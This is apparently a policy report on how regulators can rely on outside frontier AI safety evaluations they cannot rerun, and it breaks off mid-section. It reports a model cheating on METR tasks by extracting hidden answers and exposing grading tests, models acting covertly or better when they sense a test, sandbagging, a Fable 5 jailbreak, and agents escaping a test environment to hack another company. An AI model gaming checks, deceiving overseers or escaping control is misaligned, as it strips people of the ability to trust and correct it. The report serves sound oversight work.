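# How Regulators Can Rely on Third-Party AI Safety Evaluations They Cannot Reproduce

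## What does a regulator rely on when it accepts an outside AI safety evaluation?

Third-party AI safety evaluations are tests and structured investigations of AI models by organisations outside the companies that build them. The evaluators examine what a model can do, such as help a beginner make a pathogen or break into a computer network, and whether the company's safeguards stop people from using it that way. They mostly study frontier models, which are general-purpose models that are among the most capable available.

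Governments have begun to base decisions on outside AI safety evaluations. In September 2026 California's governor signed one law setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes how the state's earlier frontier AI law, SB 53, divides the work. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies verify the companies' claims. Verification is the harder part because officials can rarely repeat an outside evaluation, so their decisions depend on how far they trust the people who did it.

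### One decision and the chain behind it

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, two models from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic then took both down for everyone, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing unit, evaluated both the old and new safeguards, Jacobs reports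 in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*. At the end of June the government let Fable 5 return to the market.

Federal officials had their own testing unit, but a state agency without one would have had to rely on someone else's report. In both cases, a test, an evaluator's judgement and a report come between the developer's claim and the official's decision, and the official takes something on trust at every step.

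A regulator relies first on the claim that the evaluation tests. On the day of the ban, Anthropic stressed that no tester had yet found a "universal jailbreak", which its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) defines as a method that bypasses the safeguards very broadly and unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. Amazon's technique was narrower, so the claim could be true and the government could still have reason to worry. An official who takes the developer's claim as the thing to test has already accepted the developer's idea of safety. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, complains that in European enforcement nobody compels developers to disclose that they have made decisions about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing.

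When an evaluator tests the claim, the regulator trusts that the evaluator had the right version of the model and enough time to test it thoroughly. Time is often short. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model after agreeing to five, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The result also depends on elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training. A tester who puts little effort into it will underestimate the model. A British government team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.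 If the team had stopped after five, it would presumably have reported that the safeguards held.

A test produces transcripts and scores, and a person has to decide what they mean, such as whether a model that solves staged hacking puzzles could attack a real network. This can take judgement about attackers as well as software, as when Anthropic concluded that whatever still got past its new filter either drew on public information or gave an attacker no meaningful help. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, points out that interpreting a result accurately can also take detailed knowledge of how the test was built. Officials seldom have that knowledge, so they rely on the evaluator's skill. They also rely on the evaluator's candour, but Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind California's two new laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that some evaluators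 admit to watching their words because they hope the companies will invite them back.

The report includes only part of this. Evaluators told NPR that there is no common standard for what goes into a report. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals the exact test conditions, or whether anyone softened or withheld bad findings. An official who has only the published version trusts that nothing important was left out or redacted at the developer's request.

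An evaluator cannot decide for the official whether a result is good enough. Even if the filter does block 99 percent of attempts, whether that is enough depends on how much harm the remaining attempts could do, the burden on ordinary users (the new filter also rejects more harmless programming requests) and what the law demands. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) assigns decisions about acceptable risk to the government, which answers to Parliament. The committee's plan, as summarized in the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, leaves technical evidence to the government's testing institute and enforcement to a separate regulator. An official who asks an evaluator "is it safe?" and accepts the answer lets the evaluator decide the political question as well as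 the technical one. The official also assumes that the model hasn't changed since the evaluation, but developers change models constantly. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

### Evaluation, audit, accreditation, certification

An evaluation is a test or structured investigation of what a model can do, tends to do, or cannot do because of its safeguards. An audit is broader. The auditor checks a developer's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard, and may need to interview staff and read internal records. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to carry an assurance level, a stated degree of confidence in its conclusions. The evaluator is the outside organisation that conducts the evaluation or audit.

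Accreditation is an authorised body's formal recognition that an evaluator is competent and impartial for a defined kind of work. People often confuse it with certification, which is a formal statement that a product, system or company meets a given standard. Accreditation does not guarantee that an evaluator will judge a particular model correctly, and an evaluator without it may still be right.

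### Who does the testing

The field is small, and the same few names turn up in most developers' reports.

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, is best known for measuring how long and difficult a task models can complete on their own.
- Apollo Research looks for deception, such as a model hiding its abilities or its aims.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies model behaviour and builds tools for examining it.
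- SecureBio covers biology, including the knowledge a would-be weapon-maker might want.
- Commercial firms are arriving. The consultancy Accenture supplies embedded evaluators, who work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body with about 100 staff and £360 million of public money behind it.
- CAISI, its American counterpart, is smaller and will receive about $10 million this year.

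Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can count on getting access to a model. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers, as *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes. UK AISI, which is not a regulator, does the same. In a letter published in September 2026, UK AISI said that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to a model called Mythos 5.1. By October, a British minister had announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

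### Four things "checking" can mean

A regulator that "checked" an evaluation could have done any of four different things. Anthropic's 99 percent figure illustrates the differences.

1. Reproducing the result means running the same evaluation again, independently, and comparing. The regulator would need the filter, Amazon's technique and the same set of attempts. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member firms develop frontier models, replication may take a near-identical version of the model and complete documentation, down to the exact prompts and scoring rules, and these are often hard to get. Reproduction catches mistakes in the running of a test. It does nothing about a badly designed test, which will happily give the same misleading number twice.
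2. Re-analysing the data means taking the recorded attempts and the model's answers and scoring them afresh. A regulator could find miscounted blocks this way, or form its own view on whether the leftover one percent was really harmless. It would still be assuming that the recordings are genuine and complete.
3. Inspecting the working papers means going through the plans, logs, drafts and correspondence behind the report. This is how an official might learn that the evaluator ran ten tests and reported six. An error that nobody noticed or wrote down will not be there to find.
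4. Reading the report means just that. A careful reader can see whether the conclusions follow from the stated results and whether the evaluator admits the limits of the work. The results themselves remain a matter of trust.

### How a novice can judge an expert

Philosophers have worried about the official's position since Plato, who wondered how anyone but a doctor could tell a real doctor from a fake. The most useful modern treatment is *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), which considers a novice choosing between two experts who disagree. The novice cannot judge the subject and has no time to learn it. Goldman argues that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reasons to think the expert has good ones, so he thinks the philosopher John Hardwig went too far in calling laypeople's reliance on experts blind. He names five places where a novice can look for reasons to trust an expert.

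A regulator can rely first on the experts' arguments. Many of their premises will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. But if one expert answers every objection and her rival leaves some unanswered, the novice can take this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first expert knows more. A polished delivery is a poor sign, because it can be coached. The Fable 5 dispute partly allowed this kind of comparison. Anthropic could reply to the Amazon finding that several less capable models spotted the same flaws, and anyone with the Amazon demonstration could try it on those models. A regulator with one confidential evaluation and no rival to it is worse off than Goldman's novice, because nobody is there to raise objections. How well it can weigh the arguments then depends on how much of the reasoning it is legally allowed to see.

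Agreement among experts looks like the obvious remedy, and here Goldman is at his most deflating. Let H be the hypothesis that a developer's safeguards meet the standard. If evaluator X approves them, the weight of her approval is a ratio: the chance that she approves if H is true, divided by the chance that she approves if H is false. When evaluator Y approves as well, the official should multiply by a further ratio:

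P(Y approves, given that X approves and H is true) ÷ P(Y approves, given that X approves and H is false)

If Y copies X blindly, both of these chances are 1, so their ratio is 1 and the official learns nothing new from Y's approval. The ratio is still 1 if Y follows X only 80 percent of the time, or 40, as long as he is just as likely to follow her when she is wrong as when she is right.

A second approval is weaker evidence if the second evaluator tends to copy the first. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each evaluator approves 90 percent of adequate safeguards and 30 percent of inadequate ones, and that the official initially thinks the safeguards are equally likely to be adequate or inadequate. One approval raises the probability that they are adequate to 75 percent. A second approval raises it to 90 percent if the evaluators' errors are independent. If the second evaluator copies the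 first 80 percent of the time and otherwise judges independently, a second approval raises it only to about 77 percent.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but he denies that Goldman's principle holds in general and argues that its formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. The principle is open to at least some doubt, because a follower who chose his guru carefully does give you a little evidence about the guru. But the danger Goldman describes is common in AI evaluations. Three evaluators can easily make the same mistake if they all test a version the developer picked and rely on the developer's description of it.

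The next source of evidence is appraisals by other experts, in which Goldman includes credentials. A degree or an accreditation shows that an established authority judged the holder competent, so it is about as reliable as that authority's judgement. The independence problem can also arise here, since certifiers tend to approve of people who share their methods and beliefs. Credentials for AI evaluators are only now being developed, and an official needs some expertise to know which ones are meaningful.

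Interests and biases are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored analyses reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap is large, though it does not prove that money biased anyone's judgement, since companies may prefer to sponsor studies of drugs they already expect to do well. NPR reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies apart from free computing power, but has disclosed that this and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Goldman worries more about a bias that runs through a whole field, because then the corroborating experts share it too. Evaluators who all depend on developers for access could easily share such a bias.

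Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an astronomer can assess it today, but anyone there can check it on the day, and an astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right shows novices that she knows something they don't. Some claims about AI models also become easier to check with time. If an evaluator reports that a model's safeguards are hard to break, many people will probably try to break them once the model is released. But if an evaluator concludes that a model could not help anyone build a biological weapon, a year without incident is only weak evidence that the evaluator was right, because very few people will have tried to use it that way.

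## Why can the regulator not simply run the evaluation again?

Instead of judging experts by their credentials and track records, a regulator could run the evaluation itself and check whether it gets the same answer. This is hard to do with frontier models. More money or stronger legal powers would remove some of the obstacles, but others would remain because they come from the way the models work.

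### Getting hold of the model

The regulator needs the version of the model that the evaluator tested, which is often not the one on sale. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it the finished model, a "railfree" version, and access to the raw chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes before it answers). A regulator with an ordinary customer account would probably have had only the finished model.

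Safeguards can hide a model's abilities. If a model refuses a question about pathogens, the tester can't tell whether it could have answered, but a criminal who gets past the safeguards will find out. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that commercial services also cap the number of requests a customer can make, which may leave a tester with too few results to mean much.

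A law could remove this obstacle by entitling the regulator to the same access as the evaluator, but the regulator would then have to guard that access against misuse. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to help with a cyberattack, and that anyone who can study the safety filters may learn how to bypass them. They think developers can manage most of these risks with controlled interfaces, non-disclosure agreements and supervised review rooms, as other industries do. That seems plausible if one well-run agency has access, but less so if fifty state agencies do.

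The tested version of the model must also still exist. In April 2026 UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower". UK AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. A regulator that tried to reproduce the April result on the newer checkpoint could have got quite a different answer even if nobody had made a mistake.

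A law could require developers to keep every tested version available, and storing a version would cost little compared with training it. But the regulator would then be rerunning the evaluation on a model that people may no longer use.

Even the same version of a model can behave differently depending on which company runs it. Some providers store a model's numbers at lower precision or let it read less text at once, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Faulty software can also degrade a model in ways that overall scores don't reveal. The institutes tell evaluators to record which provider they used and to investigate large gaps between their scores and published ones.

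### Secret tests

An evaluator may have good reasons to withhold the test itself. If the questions get out, developers may train on them, perhaps by accident, and later models will score higher than their abilities justify. Some of the material is also hazardous. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is partly a list of the steps that people get stuck on. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) explains that working out how a model could lead to real harm often requires highly sensitive information about particular methods and the people who might use them.

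Legislators could require evaluators to show such material to officials with security clearance. This would solve most of the problem for a national regulator, although each extra copy makes a leak more likely. A regulator could write its own questions instead, but that would be a new evaluation. If the two results differed, the regulator wouldn't know whether the evaluator had made a mistake or the new questions were harder.

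### Money and people

Computing is often the cheap part of rerunning an evaluation. Among the published results discussed here, only ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives prices. Each run of its test, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. A government can afford that, though the total rises quickly if it wants to repeat many tests many times.

Skilled labour is the bigger difficulty. In 2024, UK AISI described three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and writing up the results. Tests that need manual work, such as inventing new ways round the safeguards, take one to two weeks. The deepest investigations take several weeks, because specialists probe the model and sometimes run trials comparing what people can do with and without its help. UK AISI said then that its specialists usually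 tried each scenario only once, so even UK AISI had generally not reproduced that part of its own work.

With more money, a regulator could buy computing power immediately, but hiring experts would take longer. Few people know both weapons biology and how to test a language model, and a regulator that hires them may take them from the evaluators it relies on.

### Luck

Language models usually choose each next word partly at random, and testers can adjust the randomness with a setting called temperature. Even at a temperature of zero, answers can differ between runs, partly because the provider processes requests in batches, which can slightly alter the results. Two teams that follow the same procedure can therefore get different scores.

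Small numbers of attempts make this much worse. UK AISI saw three successes in ten. Suppose each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, p. The usual 95 percent interval leaves out values of p so low that three or more successes would be a fluke, and values so high that three or fewer would be:

P(3 or more successes in 10) = 0.025 when p ≈ 0.07

P(3 or fewer successes in 10) = 0.025 when p ≈ 0.65

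If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 percent to 65 percent. Even if the true rate were exactly 30 percent, a perfect repeat of the evaluation would give three successes only about 27 percent of the time. About 30 percent of the time, it would give at most one success or at least five. A regulator that got five would therefore be wrong to accuse the evaluator of error on the basis of that difference alone.

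The same arithmetic applies to the newer checkpoint, which had six successes to the older one's three. The model may well have improved, but if both versions had a true success rate of 45 percent, a gap of three or more would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons.

For a dangerous ability, the reassuring result is no successes at all. If a model fails n times in a row, the highest success rate that is still plausible comes from setting the chance of n failures to 5 percent:

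(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate as high as about 26 percent. It takes about 300 failures in a row to bring that upper limit down to 1 percent. Even then, an attacker with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts.

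A regulator with more money can run more attempts, but each additional attempt improves precision less. Thirty successes in a hundred attempts would narrow the range for the true success rate to about 21 to 40 percent, and halving the width of that range would take about four times as many attempts. UK AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so a hundred attempts could use ten billion.

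### One model, several right answers

More attempts do not help when the score depends on a choice of method. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme case. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the evaluation used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

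METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it slipped code into its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests used to grade it. METR then had to decide how to score the attempts in which it cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
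|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Throw those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

All three estimates come from the same set of attempts, and which is most useful depends on the question. An employer who wants to know whether the model will do the job as asked would count cheating as failure, while an official worried about hacking might count breaking into the grading system as a skill. METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Even a perfect repeat of METR's test would therefore not give a regulator all the reasons for that conclusion.

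The software around a model, which testers call a harness, can matter as much as the scoring. The harness passes the task to the model, carries out the model's actions and determines what the model can remember. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the puzzle-game test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 percent with a "provider adapter".

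The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. The headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is nearly as large when the settings match. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness and 98.6 percent in the adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7 percent in the adapter.

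OpenAI had argued for this kind of change two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public puzzles from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI argues that tests should use the same settings as its products. It has an obvious interest in the higher score, but its argument is good if the aim is to learn what customers can do with the model. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness so that every company's model is tested under the same conditions, which makes sense for comparing models. A regulator worried about misuse should usually care more about the higher score, since a determined attacker will use whatever set-up works best.

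TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of 99.9 percent for Astra with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol spread widely, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits that its own launch coverage also made this mistake, and an official who sees only the scores could easily make it too.

A law could require evaluators to keep a full record of their set-up. The International Network's guidance already calls for complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs, along with the code version, provider and settings. With those records, a regulator would have a decent chance of reproducing a particular score, but would still have to decide whether it was the right score to care about. The same guidance warns that elicitation can also overestimate a model's capabilities if testers tune their prompts on the same questions that produce the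 final score.

### When national institutes ran the same tests

In late 2024, three government institutes tried something close to reproduction under nearly ideal conditions. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes how American, British and Singaporean teams tested the same openly available model, Llama-3.1 405B, on the same public questions. Their experts met every week, and they did not have to get access from a developer or keep a test secret.

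On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Singapore's team first scored the model at 89.9 percent, the UK's at 94.8 and the US's at 96.4. The British and American teams gave margins of error of about half a point, so chance is unlikely to explain Singapore's low score. The teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text, and to limits on how much working the model could write. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

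On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the gap was wider and did not come from a bug. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the US team's run, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the UK's. The US team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other teams gave it basic ones. Elicitation made this difference on a test with no hazardous content and no safeguards to interfere. A regulator that had only the UK report and reran the test with the US prompts might have concluded that the UK team was incompetent.

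The second exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes looked at whether results change with the language of the test. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, lists the difficulties the testers met across ten languages, including imperfect translation, the limits of automatic scoring and subjective grading.

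Grading caused trouble again in July 2025, when the network tested AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. Half of the exercise put agents in situations where they might commit fraud or leak private information, and both people and AI models judged what they did. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one AI judge disagreed with the human graders in about 23 percent of cases and the other in about 28 percent. In most languages, the AI judges were more lenient than the human graders. A regulator that replaced an evaluator's human graders with a model to save money could therefore change many of the verdicts, even if the agents were unchanged.

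In the other half of the exercise, testers from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two models sets of hacking puzzles, then changed one setting at a time. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the changes made little difference to the success rate. Neither rewording the instructions nor removing one of the agents' tools had a significant effect, and doubling the token limit barely helped. So a repeat need not match the original in every detail, but it is hard to know beforehand which details matter. The results cover only two models, and a stronger model might well have made better use of the extra tokens.

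Temperature was the exception, but the published accounts of its effect contradict each other. Seah and colleagues report that higher temperatures hurt "Model E" and did not affect "Model F", whereas UK AISI's summary reverses the two models. This looks like a simple mix-up, but someone relying on the summary couldn't spot it.

Luck also affected the results. On 45 of the 79 puzzles in one set, Model F succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others, and Model E did the same on 39. Evaluators can report such results as the average success rate or as the share of puzzles solved at least once, and the second figure will be much higher. The models also ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. A regulator that reused that environment would have reproduced the faults along with the scores.

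### Models that recognise a test

Even if a regulator overcomes all of this and repeats an evaluation exactly, the result may mislead, because a model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently than in ordinary use. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that in tests of behaviour, the model may act more honest or cooperative than it really is, especially if it infers that its developer will release it only if it looks safe. In tests of ability, it may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

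The best evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour comes from experiments that alter the model's reasoning. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes one that Apollo ran with OpenAI on the model o3. When the researchers removed passages in which the model reasoned that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions, in which it secretly worked against its instructions, rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. If altering the reasoning simply made the model behave worse, the insertions should have raised the rate too.

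Repeating an evaluation cannot correct the error that arises when a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Suppose a model acts covertly 24 percent of the time in real use but 13 percent of the time when it recognises a test. Running the test ten thousand times instead of ten would estimate the 13 percent more precisely, but the result would still be wrong about real use. If a second team also got 13 percent, people would become more confident in the wrong number.

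Testers can look in the model's written reasoning for signs that it knows it is being tested, and they often find them. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that in 14 percent of samples GPT-5 showed that it knew it was undergoing a test of its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intended. Apollo could not rule out that the model behaved better in the tests than it would elsewhere. Apollo more or less gave up on testing Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage of Anthropic's documentation that Ivanov quotes on the forum LessWrong, Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments.

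A model may also recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5 percent of cases, while the model stated its awareness in only 0.8 percent. Judging by these figures, which Apollo cites, a regulator who can read only the written reasoning will probably miss most cases of test awareness.

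Apollo wants developers to give outside evaluators the tools that the developers' own staff use, including ways to dampen a model's internal representation of being in a test. As an evaluator, Apollo has an interest in getting more access, but it is hard to see how anyone could run experiments that dampen this representation without it. Legislators could require developers to provide the tools, and a regulator could then use them too. The tools would not yet be enough, because measuring a model's unspoken awareness of being tested is still an open research problem, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science acknowledges.

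Problems may also become harder to detect. METR took some comfort in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If a later model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, METR says it could become more worried, because the model might have learned to hide them. A regulator that reran the tests on such a model would get the same clean result, and still would not know whether the model was behaving well or hiding its misbehaviour.

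## What do current laws require, and what can regulators demand to see?

A regulator can seldom settle much by rerunning an evaluation, so it has to work with what the developer and the evaluator hand over. Depending on the law, this may include test transcripts and the evaluator's working papers, or only a summary.

As of December 2026, no American AI law in force requires frontier developers to give outside evaluators access. California's SB 53 took effect in January but relies on what developers disclose. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois will not require audits until 2028. The European Union's AI Act goes furthest, because it lets officials examine a model themselves. At the federal level, the United States has a bill and a voluntary accord. In November, California's government published recommendations for rules much stricter than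 any of the state laws.

### Which companies and which dangers

The three states regulate almost the same companies. A model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Few models pass the computing threshold today, but Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's threshold is lower, at 10²⁵ operations, so it covers more models. The state laws also apply to developers based elsewhere if people in the state can use their models.

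The state laws also cover only one class of harm. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A test of whether a chatbot gives teenagers bad advice falls outside this definition.

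Lawyers disagree about New York's thresholds. Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* puts New York's threshold at 100 people and adds a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely follows the thresholds in California's law and New York's amended law. Mondaq's higher figures probably come from the law as New York passed it, before the amendment.

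### California and New York rely on disclosure

SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they will assess and manage catastrophic risks, but it sets no safety standard of its own. When they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and states the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can apparently say so and still comply.

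California officials receive some information that the public doesn't. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, large developers also submit confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries are useful because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before anyone outside has access to it. But the developer writes the summary, and if it concludes that a model gives little help to someone making a pathogen, SB 53 gives the state no express right to see the transcripts behind that conclusion.

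In 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have let the Attorney General see an unredacted audit report on request, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An early draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. The bill's author dropped this requirement to satisfy opponents.

The incident reports have a gap too. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that SB 53 sets a high threshold for which incidents developers must report. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In September, Newsom asked for ways to expand the definition of a reportable incident to include this kind of loss of control, which suggests he doubted the existing definition covered it.

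If a developer breaks SB 53, the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million. He can also sue under other laws. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*, he sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. A lawsuit can force a company to produce internal documents, so a state can use one to get evidence that its AI law doesn't entitle it to. But lawsuits are slow and usually begin after something has gone wrong.

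The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* offers the best defence of this light approach. Ziosi and co-authors describe an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence that later laws can draw on. It leaves safety practices to the companies for now because they have most of the technical expertise.

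This is a good reason not to write test procedures into a statute, because they would soon be out of date. It is a much weaker reason for the state to settle for summaries, since a right to read the logs of whatever tests a company chose to run would not stop the company from changing its methods. The Carnegie paper seems to accept that the state is not yet well equipped to check companies' claims, since it recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also treats the level of detail in the frameworks as an open question. The detail matters because a promise to "test appropriately" commits a developer to almost nothing, and it would be hard to show that the developer had broken it.

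The Carnegie report discloses in its list of authors that several contributors now work for organisations with a stake in these questions. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, has joined OpenAI. Michael Chen has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, and Conrad Stosz works at the evaluator Transluce.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same template and also requires no audit. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), New York can fine a repeat offender up to $3 million, while California's maximum stays at $1 million, but the RAISE Act lacks the whistleblower protections that California and Illinois provide. This omission matters because New York depends on developers' own reports, and an employee may be the only person willing to tell officials that a report is misleading.

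### Illinois requires an audit but not the full report

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from transparency to verification. From 2028, each large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models, but doesn't need a licence.

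The audit covers only whether the developer complied with the part of the Act about frameworks and transparency reports, which requires the developer to follow the framework it wrote. Suppose a framework treats a model as dangerous only if it can guide a complete beginner through every step of making a pathogen. The auditor can check that the developer ran the test and applied that threshold. The Act does not require the auditor to assess whether the threshold should have been lower, or to test the model. A developer with a lax framework could therefore pass more easily than one with a more ambitious framework, which could end up with a list of deviations.

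TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected for a different reason. Its representative told legislators that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards or certifications, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, replied that small specialist firms and the big accounting firms could already do the work. That may be true, but it doesn't address what auditors would measure developers against. The Act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but there are far fewer of these for frontier AI than for financial auditing, where the phrase has a long history.

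The auditor can see all material reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect real secrets, but they may also leave the auditor with sparse working papers, and an official who later wanted to check the audit would then have little to inspect.

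The auditor's report must cover:

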